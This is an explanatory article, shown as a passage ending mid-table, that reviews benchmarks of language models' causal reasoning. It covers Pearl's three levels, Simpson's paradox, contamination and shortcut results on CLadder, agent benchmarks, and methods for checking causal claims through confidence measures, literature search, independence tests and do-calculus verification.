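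Some "errors" look like reasonable readings. In one e-CARE pair, a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and elimination processes are adopted "to achieve that". The label is no, even though the wording connects the two. The label is also no for the gunman who walked into the office and later fled. The model's reasoning was poor, but he couldn't have fled the office without entering it.

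Annotators can also mark causal links that are not there. In a sentence about Greece, people protest against spending cuts that lenders demanded before granting a loan to keep the country from defaulting. The annotators marked "protest" and "keep" as causally related, although the protests did not keep Greece from defaulting. At most, the need to avoid default led to the cuts, which led to the protests.

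Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no question about "a causal relationship" leaves the term undefined. Zeng and colleagues define a cause as a precondition that will inevitably produce its effect. Taken literally, this rules out a causal link between the earthquake and the injuries, since an earthquake of that size doesn't always hurt anyone. Under a looser definition, a cause is anything without which the effect would not have happened, so the gunman's entry counts.

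The choice of test pairs can affect scores even more than the labels. On Causal-TimeBank, the example-based method of Hao and colleagues had a precision of 13.8% with pairs prepared as in the 2023 ChatGPT study, and 84.3% with another research group's procedure, which creates unrelated pairs by combining events at random. Random pairs are probably easier to reject than events that a journalist put in the same sentence. Recall, which is measured only on the causal pairs, also rose from 36.3% to 89.4%, so those pairs or their context must also have been easier.

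## What do benchmarks of causal reasoning measure?

Spotting causes in news reports is only one of the skills that researchers test under the heading of causal reasoning. Their benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, require models to do at least four different things:

| What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall a known link | Does smoking cause lung cancer? |
| Apply causal rules to stated facts | A and B are unrelated, but each correlates with C. Does A cause C? |
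| Read causes from a text | According to this report, what caused the patient's heart attack? |
| Analyse or gather data | Here are the records of 500 patients. Did the drug help them? |

A model that can output thousands of medical facts may still make errors when interpreting a table of patient records, so a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how it will score on the others.

### Three levels of causal question

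Many benchmarks also sort their questions into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what would happen if someone changed something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sums up the levels as "What is?", "What if?" and "Why?".

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, and its doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases:

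| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful overall, although patients who took it did better in both groups. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Here is a question from each level:

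- Association: Did patients who took the drug recover more often than those who didn't? (No.)
- Intervention: Would more patients recover if everyone took the drug than if no one did? (Yes.)
- Counterfactual: Would the patients who took the drug have done worse without it? (Yes.)

The benchmark CLadder (2023) consists of yes-or-no questions like these. The intervention question takes three steps:

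1. Name the graph. Severity affects who gets the drug and who recovers, so the arrows are severity → drug, severity → recovery and drug → recovery.
2. Choose the adjustment. Severity is a common cause, so compare patients with and without the drug within each group, then weight each group by its share of all patients.
3. Compute the effect. Half of the patients are mild cases, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if everyone took the drug, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 if no one did. The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

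In Pearl's notation, the 0.70 is P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" means giving the drug to everyone. The 58% in the table is P(recovery | drug), the recovery rate among only the patients who happened to get it.

The counterfactual question uses different weights because 400 of the 500 patients who took the drug were severe cases. Without the drug, 40% of those 400 and 80% of the other 100 would have recovered, for a total of 240 patients instead of 290.

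These answers depend on the causal graph as well as the numbers, so a question that gives only the table has no single right answer. Suppose the two groups are instead patients with and without a complication that the drug itself can cause. The complication is part of the drug's effect, and adjusting for it would hide the harm. If nothing confounds the comparison, the correct total effect is the overall difference, a drop of 14 points.

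### Do models recall causal links or work them out?

Some tests give a model only the names of variables. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that language models could infer causal links from these names better than statistical methods could from data. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo draw causal graphs from variable labels. Survey participants judged its graphs the most accurate, slightly ahead of graphs by human experts and far ahead of those that causal machine learning produced from data.

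Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that models achieve such results by repeating causal statements they have read. In their example, a person could discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures on many mountains, but a language model only needs to have read it in an encyclopedia. This would explain how a model can answer causal questions even though observational data alone can't settle what causes what. People did the experiments, and the training text contains their conclusions. The text also contains false claims, so a model that learns this way will sometimes repeat those instead.

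The two sides disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Zečević and colleagues themselves write that a model counts as causal for a given question if it knows the right answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. Recall is enough for someone who wants to know whether smoking causes cancer, but not for a scientist studying a link nobody has described.

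In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), including Kıcıman's co-author Amit Sharma, tested how much GPT-4 recalls of six causal graphs from a popular public collection. Given only a graph's name, GPT-4 listed the variables perfectly for three of the six, which it could not have done by causal reasoning. When given the variables and asked for the arrows, it scored an F1 of 1.00 on the three small graphs and 0.36 to 0.49 on the larger ones. The perfect arrow scores are weaker evidence of memorization than the variable lists, because a model that knows that smoking causes lung cancer could draw such arrows without having seen the graph. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* found similar signs of memorization in newer open models. Four of five large models named all seven variables of one well-known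 graph, while the small Llama 3.1 8B named only one.

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs from studies that appeared after the models' training data ended. One method of asking a language model for a graph had an F1 of 0.93 on an old graph about lung disease, but only 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease with a similar number of variables. One explanation is that the model could not have memorized the new graph. Another is that the new graph is less certain, since its five experts disagreed substantially and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. Combining the language model's graph with a statistical method raised the F1 to 0.67, so even partly recalled knowledge was useful.

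Changing a question can help to separate recall from reasoning:

| Change | If the model only recalls | If it reasons from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Replace real names with invented ones | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Keep the names but reverse the correct answer | It repeats the old answer | Its answer changes |
| Remove a fact that the answer depends on | It still gives the old answer | It can't tell |

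Results with invented names are mostly evidence that models do more than recall causal facts. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder was only 5.34 points lower with nonsense words than with stories that fit common sense. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on interventions involving random letters, real variables with well-known links, and real variables with no known link. GPT models did about equally well across the three overall, but had the most trouble with the unlinked real variables. Familiar words may reduce accuracy most when a question contradicts what the model knows about them.

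### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* tests whether a model's answer changes when it should. One of its pairs of questions is about umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season? (No.)
- Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

The model trains on one question from each pair and answers the other in the test. If it relies on similar wording, it will copy the answer from training and be wrong. Other pairs use the same forms with the answers reversed, so the form of a question doesn't give away its answer. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during a city's budget week.

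Models did poorly when trained only on yes-or-no answers, and better when also trained on written reasoning. But accuracy dropped when the researchers put an irrelevant passage in front of that reasoning, though it dropped less for models whose training had gradually removed the written steps. The benchmark is therefore more informative about training methods than about what a finished model knows. A model could also answer the umbrella questions from its knowledge of monsoons.

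People also fail reversed questions, so failing one doesn't prove that a model only recalls. In one example from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a bowl of soup stands on a table while someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often choose "warmer". Across all the everyday questions, people were right 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

### Rules without familiar facts

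Corr2Cause, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), removes familiar facts by describing variables only by letters. Each question states that there are no hidden variables, lists which variables correlate, and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only A → C ← B fits, so the claim that A directly causes C is valid. If instead all three variables correlate, but A and C become independent once B is held fixed, three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. The claim that A directly causes B is true in only one of them, so it is invalid.

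In 2023, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100 on these questions, hardly better than the 26.4 it would have gotten by answering "valid" every time. Its accuracy was 64.6%, but because most of the claims are invalid, answering "invalid" every time would have gotten 84.8%.

Training helped, but the skill did not transfer to new wording. The small model RoBERTa-Large reached an F1 of 94.7 after training on more than 200,000 examples. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin, Liu and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they instead replaced the letters A, B and C with Z, Y and X.

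Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, gave models one question for each step of the PC algorithm, a standard method of finding causal graphs. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, deletes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out directions, starting with colliders. All five models tested did better this way, and the gains held up under rewording and new variable names. Since the steps are mechanical, a current model that reasons before answering may do far better than GPT-4 did.

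### CLadder's high scores

Newer models do clearly better on CLadder than older ones. A program generates the benchmark's questions by choosing a causal graph, probabilities and a story, calculating the answer, and writing everything out in English. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and tested a series of OpenAI models on them. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
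|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already reached 95.33% on CLadder in 2025. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained the model to write out a causal graph before reasoning about it. DeepSeek-R1 produced the training examples from CLadder's own questions, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer. The best prompting method they tried without this training reached 72.88%. They put human accuracy at 94.8%.

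Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores show reasoning about causal graphs. Their main concern is contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions, or close copies, during training. Generating new questions should prevent a model from memorizing the answers. But CLadder's program and sample questions have been public since 2023, and a model that has seen enough of these questions can learn the patterns in them.

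Some of those habits reveal the answer. For questions about the average effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities in the text is nearly always enough. If the drug question listed the mild cases first, for instance, the rates of 80% and 90% would suggest the right answer, and a model could ignore severity. In questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on the wording. It is always "no" if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether one cause does not affect the other. These answers are correct because neither cause affects the other in a collider graph, but they don't depend on the correlation given in the question.

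Clarke and colleagues tested how well such shortcuts work by training a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It used only surface features, such as question length, a few of the probabilities and whether certain phrases appeared. It was 86.8% accurate, more than any GPT model without reasoning.

They also trained four open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on CLadder questions with only yes-or-no answers. After 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%. Llama 3.1 8B had reached a similar 95.33% with written graphs, so the graphs may have contributed little to that result. The comparison isn't exact, because Li, Shen and colleagues separated training and test questions by story and graph, which probably made their test harder.

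Removing information that a question depends on had surprisingly little effect on frontier models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when questions left out the description of the causal graph, the background conditions, or both. The models were still right 61% to 71% of the time after Clarke and colleagues removed probabilities that the calculation needed.

### Are the models only using shortcuts?

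These experiments show that a high score on CLadder is possible without causal reasoning, but they don't show that current models get their scores that way. A person could also guess much of a missing graph from the story, for example that sicker patients are more likely to get a drug. Some answers follow from the graph alone, without the missing probabilities.

The scores for individual types of question also fit the shortcut explanation badly. The random forest got every collider bias question right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7% right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the same shortcut, it should have scored close to 100%. On counterfactual questions with strict rules, such as "the alarm rings whenever the door opens", the random forest performed at chance (48.6%), while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. GPT-5.5 must be using something other than the surface features that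 Clarke and colleagues gave the forest.

Some of the fragility may be limited to answers without reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On another, nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time. Both questions ask for an overall probability. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it.

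Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every frontier model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and reasoning made no difference. They conclude that success on CLadder does not generalize. Yet the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own. It is also odd that a model can solve nearly all of CLadder's strict counterfactuals but do no better than chance on similar ones. A problem with the prompt or the answer key might explain part of this.

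For future benchmarks, Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question-generating program secret, or at least reporting the score of a simple classifier trained on the same data. A language model would then have to score above 86.8% on CLadder, rather than 50%, for its result to be interesting.

### Causes in a passage

A model can't answer from memory if the cause appears only in the passage it is given. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,145 such passages, with three multiple-choice questions about each. It includes only cause-effect pairs that three models all judged unrelated without seeing the passage.

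One passage describes a patient with a blocked coronary artery that went untreated for four hours. The questions are:

- What caused the lack of blood to the heart muscle?
- What would happen if doctors performed a procedure to reopen the artery?
- Would less heart muscle have died if the first screening had detected the blockage?

An answer to the second question that the procedure would halve the patient's risk of death would be wrong, because the passage gives no such figure. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The models answered without solved examples in the prompt:

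| Model | Cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to models relying less on the passage. On questions about causes, the typical mistake was to pick a true but irrelevant detail. On the other two levels, models more often chose something the passage didn't support.

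The answer key may also contribute. At the first level, the correct cause is stated in the passage. For interventions and counterfactuals, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answers and human annotators edited them. These answers leave more room for disagreement. The first level also differs from Pearl's because it involves finding a stated cause rather than measuring an association.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *CausalityCheck*, went beyond the final answer. Starting from existing questions about news events, they also asked whether a question contained enough information, whether a chain of causes was valid, and how reliable a conclusion was. The full set has 8,920 questions. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

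| Model | Original question | Enough information? | Valid chain? | How reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 85.5% | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| Grok 4 | 99.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 98.8% | 79.4% | 48.6% | 34.1% |

Li, Duo and colleagues conclude that the models often find the right answer without understanding the causal chain. If so, the original questions greatly overstate their ability. But guessing whether a chain is valid would score about 50%, and it would be strange if a model that answers 98.8% of the questions correctly couldn't tell valid chains from invalid ones at all. Language models created the invalid chains by altering valid ones, and some of the altered chains may still be reasonable. The reliability labels are also vague, and two careful readers could easily apply labels such as "correct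 but prone to error" and "incorrect but prone to correctness" differently.

Replacing a real name, such as George Washington, with a made-up word raised average accuracy across the four tasks from 69.7% to 80.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 70.8% to 74.5% for GPT-5.1. Recall of the real events therefore can't explain the scores. The made-up words may have led the models to pay more attention to the text.

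### Ambiguous questions

Some causal questions have no clear answer even when the wording is simple. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which drops of a chemical fall into a tank at regular intervals until it overflows. The question is whether the last drop was a necessary cause. Without that drop, the tank would not have overflowed at that moment, but the next drop would have made it overflow shortly afterwards. The answer depends on whether "the overflow" means this particular overflow or any overflow.

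Attempts to keep a benchmark difficult can make this problem worse. Kazemi and colleagues replaced an older benchmark because leading models had scored above 90% on it, and they revised each new task until two reference models scored below 70%. Selecting questions that models get wrong is a sensible way to find hard ones, but it also favours questions whose answer key is debatable or wrong.

### Analysing data

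Most of these tests give the model everything it needs in a few sentences. Real studies start with data, and the right method depends on how the data arose. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, which has 75 simulated datasets with more than 500 rows each. The datasets cover 15 common problems, including a version of Simpson's paradox in which a treatment looks helpful overall but harms both younger and older patients. Each problem has five versions of the question. The easiest version includes the confounder and the method to use, while the hardest is only whether the treatment works.

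Du and colleagues also tested whether a brand name could outweigh the data. They gave three models records about a drink named either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. The drink was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in the other, and the name had no effect on health.

| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
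| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers matched the name in every case. Claude's answers depended on neither the name nor the data, so each of the three models was right in two of the four cases.

The ten models in the full test did substantially better on every type of problem when they could write and run code than when they had to answer directly from the raw data. A model may therefore answer poorly without code because it is hard to calculate with hundreds of rows, rather than because it misunderstands confounding.

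### Agents with tools

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models as agents that can run code for as many steps as they need. A program creates a hidden causal model, simulates data from it, and adds a story and variable names. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. An agent has to recognize that adjusting for the variables in the table can't remove this confounding. When the data can't settle a question, the only correct response is to decline to answer.

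GPT-6 Astra responded correctly to 96.1% of the tasks with a discrete answer, including tasks where the right response was to decline. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 81.4%, GPT-5.5 81.0% and the open model GLM 5.3 72.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, but its provider's safety filter blocked some of its answers. Each model attempted only about 34 of these tasks, three times each, so small differences in scores mean little. Still, current agents can solve many problems of the kind that CausalPitfalls was designed to test.

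CausalDS provides data that has already been collected. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACED-Bench, which includes a harder task in which the agent must decide what to measure. A system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to perform badly, and the agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments before it recommends a fix. The variable names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helps little. An answer is acceptable if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent's explanation of the causes is mostly right.

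GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable answer in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. How often the fix alone was good enough depended strongly on the hidden causal structure:

| Hidden structure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
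| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

(The two GPT models attempted six cases of each structure three times, and Claude attempted 60 cases once.)

The models ranked very differently on simpler questions that already named the cause and effect to investigate. With the most structured agent design, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all of these questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 62%. GPT-6 Astra's low score may partly reflect the set-up, because the agents had just four turns per question and the model's results on a related set of tasks varied from 41% to 77% with the agent design.

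Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also traced where the repair attempts failed. Most open models tested a control that affected the cause on its own in fewer than half of the cases. The strongest models usually found the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so the agents had more trouble choosing experiments than recognizing a good result.

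## How can a false causal answer be detected when the truth is unknown?

A benchmark has an answer key, but someone with a real causal question usually doesn't. They can still look for warning signs in the model's confidence and its answers to related questions, compare its answer with published studies and data, and check its written reasoning for errors.

The answers and data about dogs in this section are invented to show how each check works. In the example, a model answers yes to the question "Does owning a dog directly lower a person's blood pressure?" and gives a confidence of 90 out of 100.

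### Confident errors

A model's stated confidence of 90 is little evidence by itself that its causal answer is true. In August 2026, Kumar and colleagues reported that models stated a confidence of at least 80 for most of the false links in their study. The study used six published causal graphs with up to 186 variables, on subjects such as lung disease, COVID-19 and coal gasification. The researchers asked 12 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters whether the first variable in each ordered pair directly causes the second. They used five prompt styles with each model: variable names only, names with definitions, a request for brief reasoning, five solved examples, and examples plus reasoning.

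The table covers pairs for which the published graph has no arrow from A to B:

| What the graph has instead | Wrongly called a direct link | False links with stated confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| An indirect path from A to B | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| An arrow from B to A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Neither | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models asserted false links at a higher rate for indirect pairs than for "neither" pairs on all six graphs, and at a higher rate for reversed pairs than for "neither" pairs on five. But 89% of the false links joined "neither" pairs, because there were so many of those pairs. More than four-fifths of the questions came from the largest graph, where the variable names are codes, so the percentages mostly describe that graph. On that graph, the models found almost half of the real links, but fewer than 2% of the links they asserted were real.

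No prompt style solved the problem, and prompts that combined examples with reasoning produced the most high-confidence false links. Some of the "false" links may be real, because the makers of each published graph chose what to include. The study left out the strongest closed models.

### Four measures of confidence

Kumar and colleagues compared stated confidence with three alternatives. Here is each one for the claim about dogs:

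- **Stated confidence** is the number the model gives, divided by 100. For the dog claim it is 0.90.
- **Token probability** compares the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". If the scores are 6 and 2, the probability of "yes" is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e²) = 0.98.
- **Agreement across prompts** is the share of the five prompt styles that produce the majority answer. If four produce a yes and one a no, it is 4/5 = 0.80.
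- **Agreement across models** is the share of models that give the majority answer to the same prompt. If five out of seven say yes, it is 5/7 = 0.71.

A good confidence measure should be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To test this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of the squared gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right, the gap is 0.3 and the calibration error is 0.3² = 0.09.

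A good measure should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.8 and 1.0, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 1.0. Of the four comparisons, the right answer has the higher confidence in two, the same confidence in one and the lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

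A confidence measure can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measure | Calibration error, small models | AUROC, small models | Calibration error, large models | AUROC, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.229 | 0.358 | 0.205 | 0.448 |
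| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.661 | 0.016 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.692 | 0.024 | 0.704 |

A calibration error of 0.205 means a typical gap of about 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy (√0.205 = 0.45), and one of 0.016 means a gap of about 13 points. More often than not, stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. One possible reason is that some models gave a low number when they answered "no", meaning that a link was unlikely. Token probabilities were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

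Agreement did better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run several tests. This is weaker evidence against agreement than it sounds, because with only six graphs, even a measure that won on every graph could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest p-value the test can produce with six graphs is 2/64 = 0.031. The four measures form six pairs, so the correction multiplies the lowest p-value by six, which gives 0.1875, the lowest corrected value in the study.

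Filtering links by agreement removed some false ones but left many. When the researchers kept only links with agreement of at least 0.8 across prompts, the large models' graphs lost 44.7% of their links. Precision rose from 25% to 33%, so about two-thirds of the remaining links were false. The dog claim had an agreement of exactly 0.80, so it would have stayed in the graph.

Like rewording a question, measuring agreement can't expose an error that all the prompts or models share.

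### Reversed questions and third variables

Another check is to reverse the question and ask whether low blood pressure leads people to own dogs. A yes to both questions would suggest that the model's answers reflect an association rather than a causal direction. Both answers could still be correct, since healthier people may be more willing to take on a dog.

Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024) built a larger version of this check in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*. For each link, they asked for ten ratings from 1 to 4. Two general ratings covered whether changing A changes B and whether changing B changes A. The other eight specified the direction of each change, such as whether higher A causes lower B. They counted a contradiction when the general ratings favoured one variable as the cause and the specific ratings favoured the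 other or neither.

Six models rated 18 links between variables related to life expectancy, and half of the 108 sets of ratings were contradictory. The rate was 27.8% each for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 72.2% for GPT-3.5. These models are old, but even with newer models the check would miss a real feedback loop, because it treats equally strong ratings in both directions as no causation.

Forcing a model to choose a direction doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues gave four models a single question with three options: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or neither. With this question, Llama 3.3 70B found 79.5% of the real links, up from 7.6%, but it added so many false ones that its graphs became less accurate overall. On the largest graph, it asserted a link for 91.0% of the pairs that had none.

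For the dog claim, it may be more useful to ask how a dog would lower blood pressure, and what else could make owners differ from other people. A model might reply that owners walk more, and that people who already enjoy walking are more likely to get a dog. If dogs help only by making people walk, the word "directly" is wrong in any graph that includes walking. If people who already walk a lot get dogs, dogs may not help at all.

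A prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) asks only about direct links and offers a hidden common cause as a possible answer. But it also urges the model to consider that answer and the two causal directions more, because the researchers "need more of these options". This could easily produce false links.

No one seems to have measured how many false links this check removes when used alone. A model can probably invent a plausible mediator for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so the mediators it suggests are mainly useful as things to look for in studies and data.

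### Looking up studies

Asking a model for references is a poor substitute for searching the literature. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, eight models assessed 17 hypotheses about diabetic patients who return to the emergency room. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses to be supported. The models had to give three papers for each hypothesis they accepted, along with links, abstracts and quotations. Gemini Pro did best, but only 28 of the 48 papers it cited existed, and 21 of those supported the hypothesis. None of the 46 papers Mistral cited existed. Across all eight models, the annotators found only nine genuine quotations that supported the claim.

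The prompt may have made the models accept a hypothesis too readily, because it had them imagine they were trying to provide evidence for it. A neutral request for evidence on both sides would be a fairer test.

Real papers can also mislead, because journals publish positive results more readily than null results (publication bias). Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, tested the effect of this bias with 140 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials. Half of the treatments worked.

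| Method | Right about effective treatments | Right about ineffective treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet without retrieval | 91.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet with ten abstracts | 95.7% | 31.4% |
| Search agent, up to 3 rounds | 81.4% | 47.1% |
| Search agent, up to 20 rounds | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Search agent that stops early | 77.1% | 61.4% |

Reading abstracts made Claude more likely to endorse a useless treatment. In a simulation where 60% of the reports on such a treatment were positive, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 61% to 81% as the number of reports grew to 20. Additional reports make the system more confident in the majority view, which is wrong here. This happens only when most reports are positive. If publication bias raised the positive share only to 40%, each additional report would make the verdict more reliable.

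The agent that stops early ends its search when new abstracts no longer change its conclusion, or when the evidence it has collected starts to resemble past cases in which it went wrong. It used 3.7 rounds on average. Stopping early limits the agent's exposure to the bias but doesn't correct it, and the agent still gave a wrong verdict on 38.6% of the ineffective treatments.

Models also tend to follow whatever text they receive. When Sng and colleagues supplied sentences stating the cause and effect for every link, the share of contradictory ratings fell from 50% to 13.9% (though their figures for the separate models average 11.1%). But the sentences came from a mocked-up "true" graph, so the models became more consistent without necessarily becoming more accurate. In *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (2025), a model given a false sentence denying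 that the gene ATR affects the gene CD47 assigned a probability of zero to a link in either direction.

Suppose a search on the dog claim finds 12 studies, and nine of them report lower blood pressure among dog owners. If all nine only compared owners with other people, they share the same weakness, and counting them as nine separate confirmations would be a mistake.

### Comparing the claim with data

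A causal graph implies that some variables are independent of each other once we hold others fixed, and we can test this without knowing the true graph. Here are invented data for 1,000 people, showing how many have high blood pressure:

| | Dog owners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Walk daily | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Don't walk daily | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 400 (25%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

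Owners have high blood pressure less often, but the difference disappears when we compare people with the same walking habits. That counts against a direct link. It doesn't tell us whether dogs help, because two very different graphs fit the data equally well:

- dog → walking → blood pressure
- dog ← walking → blood pressure

If having a dog makes people walk more, giving everyone a dog would lower the rate of high blood pressure, but if people who already walk choose to get dogs, the rate would not change. Finding out which explanation is true would require an experiment, or at least records of how much people walked before they got a dog.

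With many variables, some of the independences a causal graph implies will fail in the data by chance, even if the graph is right. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) therefore compares a proposed graph with copies whose variable names have been shuffled. If the proposed graph conflicts with the data about as often as the shuffled copies do, it is no evidence that the person or model that drew it has real knowledge of the subject.

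The test needs real data, not the model's prediction of what the data would show. *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (2024) asked GPT-4 directly whether variables were independent. On one well-known graph of proteins, the model tended to answer that they were not, which again led to too many links.

### Recomputing the steps

If an answer includes a causal graph and a formula, a program can check whether the formula follows from the graph. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, wrote such a program, called DoVerifier. It uses the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's three rules of do-calculus, which state when a graph allows us to:

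1. add or remove an observation,
2. replace an intervention with an observation, or
3. remove an intervention that has no effect.

The program tries every permitted step until it reaches the target formula or runs out of options.

In the graph where dogs make people walk, nothing confounds dog ownership and blood pressure. The second rule therefore lets us replace the intervention with an observation:

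P(high blood pressure | do(dog)) = P(high blood pressure | dog) = 25%

In the graph where walkers choose to get dogs, the third rule removes the intervention:

P(high blood pressure | do(dog)) = P(high blood pressure) = 30%

The program can catch the mistake when a model draws the graph in which walkers choose dogs and then answers 25%, but it will pass a model that draws the wrong graph and calculates correctly from it.

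He and colleagues tested four small models on questions from CLadder. The middle three columns show the share of the same answers that each method accepted as right:

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
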